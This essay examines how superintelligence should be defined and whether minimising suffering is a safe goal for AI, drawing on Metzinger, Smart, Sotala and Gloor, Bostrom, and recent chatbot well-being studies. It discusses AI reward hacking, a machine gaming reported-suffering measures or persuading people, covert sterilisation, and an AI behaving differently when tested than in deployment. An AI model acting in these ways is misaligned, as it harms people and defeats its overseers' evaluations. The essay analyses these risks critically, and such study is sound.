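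Current training methods give some support to this view. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for certain results, and Dung notes that they can train it to pursue almost any reward very skilfully. Game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. But he leaves open whether developers could use as wide a range of rewards to train a system that can solve most real-world problems. Fewer goals might work for that than for training a system to win a video game.

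### Choosing what the word should mean

If a superintelligence is good by definition, "dangerous superintelligence" is a contradiction. This definition wouldn't make anyone safer, and people who worry about a machine that could wipe out humanity would need another term for it, such as "an extremely capable AI with harmful goals". It would also make nonsense of existing documents. For example, the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that developers can build it safely, which would be pointless if only beneficial machines counted.

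For this reason, medicine distinguishes a "remedy", which helps, from a "drug", which may cure, kill or do nothing. Regulators test drugs because they don't know in advance which ones are remedies.

A definition that includes goodness is also harder to apply. Evaluators can test a machine's abilities before its release, but the good it does depends partly on who uses it and may take decades to become clear. A copy in a hospital could count as a superintelligence while an identical copy in a weapons laboratory did not. Evaluators would also have to agree on what is good. They might reject a machine's conclusion even if the machine reached it out of kindness, as in Thomas Metzinger's thought experiment about a benevolent superintelligence that decides it would be better if humans didn't exist.

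Leaving goodness out of the definition has the opposite drawback, because a machine can then qualify without doing anything of value. A government could spend a trillion dollars on a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense and get a machine whose only goal is to count sand. "Super" sounds like praise, so voters and investors may assume the machine will be useful. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe a similar unspoken assumption that better-performing AI will also be more moral.

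This drawback is easier to fix. Anyone who means a beneficial superintelligence can add an adjective, as Suleyman does, and must then give evidence that it applies.

### Are the expected benefits worth the risks?

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a Stellenbosch University paper written for the collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (2026), challenges the assumption that greater intelligence is automatically useful. One proposal it criticises is to build AI data centres as fast as possible, even if they worsen climate change, in the hope that a superintelligence will then solve it.

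The paper rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence with superintelligence above humans, because caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different mental abilities, each suited to its own way of life. More intelligence can even be a disadvantage, because it may take more energy, or bring in more information than an animal can use. Whether a superintelligence would help us therefore depends on which abilities it has and what the problem requires.

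One candidate is a machine with the greatest possible ability in every dimension. The paper argues that nobody knows how to build one, and that it might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late to help the climate. The other is a more limited machine that is better than people at the relevant human abilities. It would be easier to build, but its makers might unknowingly leave out an ability it needed. It would also need enough autonomy to look for solutions people have missed, and it could use that autonomy to adopt harmful goals.

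Problems such as climate change and poverty are hard partly because many people and governments would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution has to work, be affordable, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to people. The paper points out that such a solution may not exist. It concludes that there is no good reason to expect benefits that would justify worsening the climate to try to build a superintelligence, and calls the risk "simply unacceptable".

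The point about animals is a good reason to ask which abilities a machine has, but it doesn't show that those abilities would be useless. Most of the paper's evidence about AI's weaknesses is from 2023 or earlier, before AI systems solved open problems in mathematics and were more persuasive than human experts. Persuasion is relevant to getting people to cooperate, although persuading one person to donate to charity is much easier than getting 190 governments to keep a treaty. The paper also doesn't estimate how much warming the extra data centres would cause, so it is hard to compare that harm with even a small chance of an enormous benefit.

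Technology can change what is in people's interests, so those who expect large benefits have a good reply to the point about cooperation. Suppose coal power costs 5 cents per unit and clean power costs 7. Each country would like the others to pay the extra 2 cents. If better batteries cut the price of clean power to 4 cents, every country saves money by switching, and no treaty is needed. Suleyman predicts cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040, with AI playing a big part. Someone would still have to pay to remove the carbon dioxide already in the air.

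He also cites Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with at most about 20% for doctors. These are the company's own figures, and a correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient whose disease has no treatment. But the result suggests that AI can be useful in medicine without being a maximal superintelligence.

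This is a better argument for specialised systems than for a general superintelligence. Global Policy Journal's *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* lists much larger hopes for the general kind, including cures for intractable diseases and an end to poverty, alongside a risk to human dignity. If those hopes are realistic, waiting also does harm. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, or 20 million a year. With eight billion people alive, a one-percentage-point risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A four-year delay that removed this risk would then lead to as many deaths as it prevented, if we ignore future generations. In effect, the Stellenbosch paper assumes that a superintelligence would prevent close to none of the 20 million deaths, while Suleyman hopes to prevent many of them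 with specialised systems that add little to the risk of extinction.

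## Is reducing suffering a sound test of whether such a system is beneficial?

Calling a superintelligence beneficial requires a standard for what is good. One of the simplest is whether the system reduces suffering. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed this as an aim for public policy, to replace the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* quotes a passage in which Popper writes that pleasure can't outweigh pain, especially another person's pain. Popper asks instead for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

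People who disagree about what makes a life good mostly agree that agony is bad. Relieving it also seems more urgent than adding pleasure. If a hospital had one dose of a drug that could either end a burn patient's agony or give a healthy visitor a blissful afternoon, few people would hesitate to give it to the patient. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites research suggesting that bad events have longer-lasting psychological effects than good ones. On average, people's well-being never fully recovers from disability or divorce, while the boost from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely.

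These are good reasons to give suffering extra weight, but they don't show that nothing else counts. A machine that applied the standard literally would disregard everything except suffering.

### Metzinger's benevolent machine

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that knows us well, means well, and concludes that it would be best if sentient life ended. The scenario has six steps:

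1. The machine outperforms people in every field, including moral reasoning, and people accept it as an authority.
2. It is altruistic and respects the values people gave it.
3. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more than they notice, because evolution made them deceive themselves. Their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance.
4. It discovers that suffering is more than happiness with a minus sign, because pain has an urgency that pleasure lacks. It infers that minimising suffering ranks above maximising happiness among our own values.
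5. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings. People can't see this because of "existence bias", a deep drive to go on living whatever the cost.

The machine then "decides to act benevolently", but Metzinger doesn't specify what it does. Anti-natalists, who think it is bad to come into existence, generally want people to stop having children and don't want to kill anyone. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor describes the machine as one people build to help them think about ethics, so it might only give advice.

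Metzinger wants to show that a machine could reach this conclusion out of kindness, without a programming error. He doesn't predict that any of this will happen. The machine only works out what follows from values people already have, so he doesn't assume that objective moral truths exist.

The conclusion rests mainly on steps 3 and 4, and either could be enough alone. If a typical life contains 5 units of suffering and 3 of happiness, its balance is −2, so even someone who weighs the two equally would have a reason to prevent such lives. If instead avoiding suffering has absolute priority, a single toothache would count decisively against an otherwise blissful life of a hundred years.

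Metzinger admits that step 3 might be false, and that people could perhaps make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain, possibly with the superintelligence's help. A machine that could give people lives worth living would have much less reason to want humanity to end. But he doubts that even a superintelligence could free wild animals from suffering.

Step 3 is also hard to test. The main evidence about how people's lives go is their own reports, and existence bias is a reason to distrust every cheerful report. Sotala and Gloor describe a study of slums in Calcutta, where people were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her son, her marriage and her daily prayers. Metzinger's machine could dismiss her answers as self-deception, but it could dismiss anyone's answers that way. A brain scanner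 wouldn't avoid this problem, because researchers would have to calibrate it against the same reports.

### The ruler with a painless weapon

The philosopher R. N. Smart made a simpler objection to Popper in 1958. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, he imagines a ruler with a weapon that can kill everyone instantly and painlessly. The people now alive will certainly suffer somewhat before they die naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Smart thought using it would plainly be wicked, yet it would be the ruler's duty if minimising suffering were all that mattered.

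Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and killing everyone seems to violate both principles. Smart replied that these principles depend on consequences. Tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and extinction would leave no one to suffer it. In *Negative utilitarianism*, Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, argues that a charitable reader shouldn't attribute such an extreme view to Popper. That seems fair, since Popper was writing about what governments should aim for. But a machine whose only goal is to minimise suffering would not interpret that goal charitably.

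In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that rival theories face similar objections. Traditional utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, would also recommend killing everyone if the future held more suffering than happiness. It would recommend the same even in a paradise without suffering, if slightly happier beings could take everyone's place. If the paradise had 1,000 units of happiness and its replacement had 1,001, the theory would require killing the whole population.

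Knutsson finds killing someone to make room for a happier person worse than killing to prevent suffering. Few people think the former is permissible, whereas putting down an injured animal is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing. He goes further than most who prioritize reducing suffering, because he doubts that positive well-being exists. He reports that even major accomplishments have mainly brought him relief. Many people would say their best days brought them more than that, and he acknowledges that he can't persuade them otherwise.

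His reply shows that the weapon is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. But it doesn't show that minimising suffering is a safe goal for a machine, since both theories could lead to everyone's death. Johan Gustafsson has since proposed new counterexamples that he thinks apply only to the suffering-focused theory. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that traditional utilitarianism faces worse ones.

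Knutsson also doubts that killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. Wild animals might take over the land people had used, and an AI that killed humanity might then create far more beings that suffer. These are real considerations, but they protect people only as long as the machine estimates that killing them would not reduce suffering.

### Three futures and three rankings

Suppose a machine can bring about one of three futures, with these invented totals:

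| Future | Suffering | Happiness | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured disease | 5 | 60 | 55 |
| Painless extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vast expansion into space | 30 | 500 | 470 |

The ranking depends on the rule:

| Rule | Best | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least suffering | Extinction | Cured disease | Expansion |
| Greatest net welfare | Expansion | Cured disease | Extinction |
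| Least suffering, without killing | Cured disease | Expansion | Extinction is ruled out |

Cured disease comes first only under the rule against killing, and the compromise of counting suffering more heavily than happiness doesn't change that. If each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, cured disease scores 60 − 5*w*, expansion 500 − 30*w*, and extinction 0. Expansion comes first when *w* is below about 16.7, and extinction comes first above that. For example, cured disease scores 10 when *w* = 10, below expansion's 200, and −40 when *w* = 20, below extinction's 0.

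Suppose the machine secretly makes everyone infertile and then looks after them until they die, with a total suffering of 1 and a total happiness of 12. Under that rule, this future beats cured disease, because the machine kills nobody and total suffering is 1 rather than 5. Anti-natalists would at least ask people to agree to it. To exclude secret sterilization, the rule also has to protect consent or the right to have children, which are values other than reducing suffering.

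### What people propose instead

Some philosophers still give suffering priority but change what they measure. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, appeals to needs, including the need not to suffer, to avoid the conclusion that we must end all sentient life. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, examines several ways to give pain priority over pleasure and finds none adequate as a theory of benevolence. He thinks two versions based on preferences deserve further study.

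Under a standard based on *informed preferences*, a machine is beneficial when people get what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. Smart's ruler fails this test because nearly everyone wants to live. Metzinger's machine would argue that it passes, because people would choose non-existence if they could overcome their existence bias. The standard therefore has to specify that being informed means knowing more facts and doesn't include losing the desire to live.

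Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, from 2004, applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. The machine works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together, and acts where those wishes agree. This would let it correct our mistakes as well as serve our present wishes, but it could extrapolate badly. Sotala and Gloor point out that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. A flawed procedure might preserve a value like that and rank it above relieving pain, and nobody could check the result because nobody knows the right answer.

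*Flourishing* covers more of life than pleasure and pain. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele defines it as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, such as health, relationships and purpose. A test based on flourishing would rank extinction last, because an empty planet has none. Somebody would still have to choose which aspects count and decide how much health is worth a given loss of purpose.

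*Rights*, when they act as constraints, forbid the machine to do certain things to people, even if the total would be better. They would rule out both the ruler and the secret infertility plan, but they give little guidance on which of the permitted actions is best. A machine that did nothing might violate no one's rights and help no one, so a rule about rights needs another standard alongside it.

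### Ruling out the worst futures

The concern about suffering is more useful for excluding terrible futures than for choosing the best one. Sotala and Gloor use it this way. They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They distinguish three kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the fraction is large enough in absolute numbers to dwarf all of Earth's past suffering |
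| Net suffering | At some time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones |
| Pan-generational net suffering | The same is true of all the people who will ever live |

Suffering can be vast even if only a tiny fraction of minds suffer. By one cited estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion lived in torment, that would be ten trillion minds, about 85 times the number of humans ever born, though nearly all the others might be happy.

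A superintelligence could cause suffering on a huge scale without wanting anyone to suffer. It might create huge numbers of worker programs that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to guide behaviour. It might run experiments on simulated people detailed enough to be conscious. It might also pursue values that are nearly right but contain one serious mistake. Sotala and Gloor warn that such values could produce more suffering than goals unrelated to human values.

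Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that contains a complete description, V, of what humans value. A small error, such as a flipped sign, could make it maximise −V, the opposite of everything people want. He suggested never giving a machine the complete description, so that such an error wouldn't lead it to pursue anything worse than death. This conflicts with his older proposal to extrapolate human values as fully as possible.

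People with very different values can support avoiding these outcomes. Someone who cares about rights can object that minds in torment have no way to escape, and someone who cares about flourishing can object that they aren't flourishing. But classical utilitarians might accept astronomical suffering if even more happiness couldn't be achieved without it, and people would disagree about a policy that made s-risks less likely but extinction more likely. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one risk without raising the other.

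In the example above, a limit of 1,000 units of suffering would exclude a future with 10,000 units of suffering and 50,000 of happiness, even though it has the greatest net welfare. All three original futures, including extinction, would stay within the limit. A limit on suffering therefore also needs a rule against killing.

Sotala and Gloor think it is much easier to give a machine a goal that avoids the worst futures than one that brings about the best. They suggest a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. "Reduce suffering" could be a bad fallback, because a rival superintelligence could try to control the machine by threatening to create suffering. A better fallback might be to give people time to work out what they want.

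### Which lives count, and in what units?

Health economists often count *healthy life-years*. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health as less, so a treatment that raises ten years of someone's life from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 3 healthy life-years. Another unit is the *life-satisfaction year*, a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. If a machine relieves the loneliness of 1,000 people and raises their satisfaction from 5 to 7 for a year, it produces 2,000 life-satisfaction years but perhaps no healthy life-years.

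Neither unit measures suffering directly. According to Sotala and Gloor, life satisfaction is associated with material prosperity, while good and bad feelings depend more on autonomy, respect and having someone to rely on. A machine that made people richer but lonelier could therefore raise their life satisfaction while making them feel worse.

Animals make the total much less certain. Knutsson reports how two experts rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals, from −10 to 10:

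| Animal | F. Bailey Norwood | Sara Shields |
|---|---|---|
| Caged laying hens | −8 | −7 |
| Pigs | −2 | −5 |
| Meat chickens | 3 | −8 |
| Dairy cattle | 4 | 0 |
| Beef cattle | 6 | 2 |

If a machine invented cheap chicken meat grown from cells, far fewer chickens would hatch. That would be a loss of chicken welfare by Norwood's rating and a large gain by Shields's. Evaluators would also have to decide how to weigh a point of chicken welfare against a point of human welfare.

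The test is even harder to apply to digital minds, because nobody knows which programs, if any, can suffer. Suppose a machine spares people a million units of suffering by running a billion worker programs. If the programs are conscious, each suffers 0.01 units, for a total of ten million. Running them therefore reduces expected suffering only if the chance that they are conscious is below 10%, and researchers could easily disagree about whether the chance is that low.

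Whether a machine reduces suffering also depends on how much suffering there would have been without it. Suppose suffering falls from 100 to 80 after the machine's release, but would have fallen to 70 otherwise. The machine has increased suffering by 10, although a chart of suffering over time would show an improvement. Researchers testing a medicine can estimate what would have happened without it by giving some patients a placebo. They couldn't do the same for a superintelligence that affected the whole world, because there would be no unaffected group to compare against.

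Even when suffering clearly falls, it can be unclear how much credit the machine deserves. If the machine designs a vaccine that doctors test and a charity delivers, each of the three could claim all the credit, because without any one of them the vaccine would have saved no one. An equal split would give each a third, but that is a convention that doesn't measure how much each contributed.

A machine that aims to lower reported suffering could also succeed without relieving any. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, of whom 20 report a pain level of 9 and 80 report a level of 2. The average is 3.4, and the hospital can cut it to 2 by sending the 20 patients in the most pain home, which relieves nobody's pain. A superintelligence could do the same on a larger scale, or persuade people to describe their pain as milder. AI systems were already more persuasive than human experts in the experiments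 described earlier. Metzinger's machine is an extreme case of this problem, since nobody would be left to report suffering in a world without people.

### Tests of chatbots on human well-being

Nobody can yet test a superintelligence, but since 2025 researchers have tested whether existing AI models are good for people. Some grade the models' answers, and others track users over time.

In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) graded 28 models on 1,229 questions covering character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 69% of the questions had a correct answer, often from an existing exam. The others asked for advice, and AI judges playing experts in each area graded the responses. The judges also gave marks for other areas that an answer touched on, for example when financial advice mentioned talking to family.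 The overall score is a geometric mean, to penalise weak areas.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100. No model reached 90, the level Hilliard and colleagues chose as a sign of strong alignment, though they admitted the number was somewhat arbitrary. Much stronger models have since replaced all the models tested.

The choice of areas affected the result. Gloo, the company that directed the research, added faith to six areas based on VanderWeele's work. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a path to flourishing rather than one of its main parts. Faith was o3's weakest area, at 43. Without it, the geometric mean of o3's scores would be about 78.

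The grades for advice look unreliable. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, answered only 23% of the health exam questions correctly, about the same as guessing among four options. But the AI judges gave its health advice 88, close to o3's 92. A small model may be able to give sensible general advice, but the judges may also have rewarded a caring tone more than sound medicine. The benchmark didn't measure whether people who followed the advice were better off.

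Trials with users address that question more directly. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They did so on an average of 6.6 days a week. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. After a week, its users reported a stronger wish to connect with others than the word-game players did (1.95 compared with 1.46). Three weeks may be too short to show whether they acted on that wish.

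*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes another longitudinal trial that measured loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use separately. These can move in different directions, as when someone feels less lonely because they depend on the chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used similar measures to compare voice with text. Among people who had used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with a voice version were less lonely and less dependent, but the advantage was no longer significant with longer use. Comparing people with equal usage also misses any harm that voice might cause by making people talk to the chatbot for longer.

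Observational research is less reassuring than the three-week trial. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, because people spend less time with other people. The effects are small. Among people who kept using a chatbot, the estimated indirect effects of four kinds of engagement ranged from −0.02 to −0.06 on a standardised scale, while the coefficient for users' own earlier well-being was about 0.75. These people were not randomly assigned to use a chatbot, so some may have started using one because their lives were already getting worse.

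*Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites findings that models flatter people more than human advisers do, and that flattering advice can change how people feel about their relationships. A user might rate such advice highly and end a good friendship because of it. *Position* (2026) therefore proposes asking users about their lives days or weeks later, with established questionnaires, and testing whether repeated conversations lead to regret or reliance. It also proposes using these follow-ups to train models once researchers have validated them, which would turn the questionnaires into targets, like the hospital's pain scores.

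### How much risk is a longer life worth?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies a welfare measure to superintelligence. He counts the healthy life-years of people alive now and leaves out future generations and digital minds. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people are already dying of disease and old age, so every option carries risk.

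In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%. If success only extended life from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

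The 97% figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence could stop ageing. The calculation also treats all years as equally valuable. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. His fuller models account for this aversion to risk and for progress in safety research. In many of them, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

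Maximising life-years and minimising suffering lead to very different decisions. In Bostrom's model, painless extinction means a loss of 40 years of life for each person, but this is no loss under a rule that counts only suffering. Longer lives might even be worse under that rule, because a person who lives 35 times as long suffers more in total unless suffering per year falls to one thirty-fifth of its present level or less.

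Bostrom's result also depends on whose lives count. If people who don't yet exist matter, extinction destroys far more than 40 years of life per person. Introducing an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the best date overall also depends on important factors he doesn't cover. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

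### What can evaluators check before deployment?

Some questions about a machine's effect on welfare have answers before its release, but many don't:

| Question | When evaluators could find out |
|---|---|
| Does it propose killing or sterilising people in a simulated crisis? | Before |
| Does it respect a refusal, even when it thinks the person is wrong? | Before |
| Are people lonelier after using it for a few weeks? | Before, in a small trial |
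| Does it cause rare but serious harm? | Mostly afterwards |
| What happens to friendships and jobs when everyone uses it? | Afterwards |
| Would the world have been better without it? | Only by estimate, even afterwards |
| Do its worker programs suffer? | Unknown, until there is a better theory of consciousness |

Testing a machine on simulated cases can reveal a bad goal but can't prove that its goal is good. The machine may behave differently when its actions have real effects, and by Rice's theorem no general method can check the behaviour of every possible program.

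Passing several tests can also be weak evidence of safety. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe passes each test with 90% probability, and one with a 20% risk passes with 80% probability. If each system's risk stayed the same, the safer one would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time and the riskier one 33% of the time. Such tests reliably detect a system almost certain to cause a catastrophe, but they do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

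Small trials can miss rare harms. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of finding no cases. With 100 million users, the system would harm about 10,000 people. Developers can find many such problems by releasing a system in stages, first to thousands of people and then to millions, and stopping if users do worse than a comparison group. Staged release works for harms people can detect and reverse, but it wouldn't protect them from a machine that would end humanity once it had the power to, because the first clear evidence would come too late for anyone to stop it.
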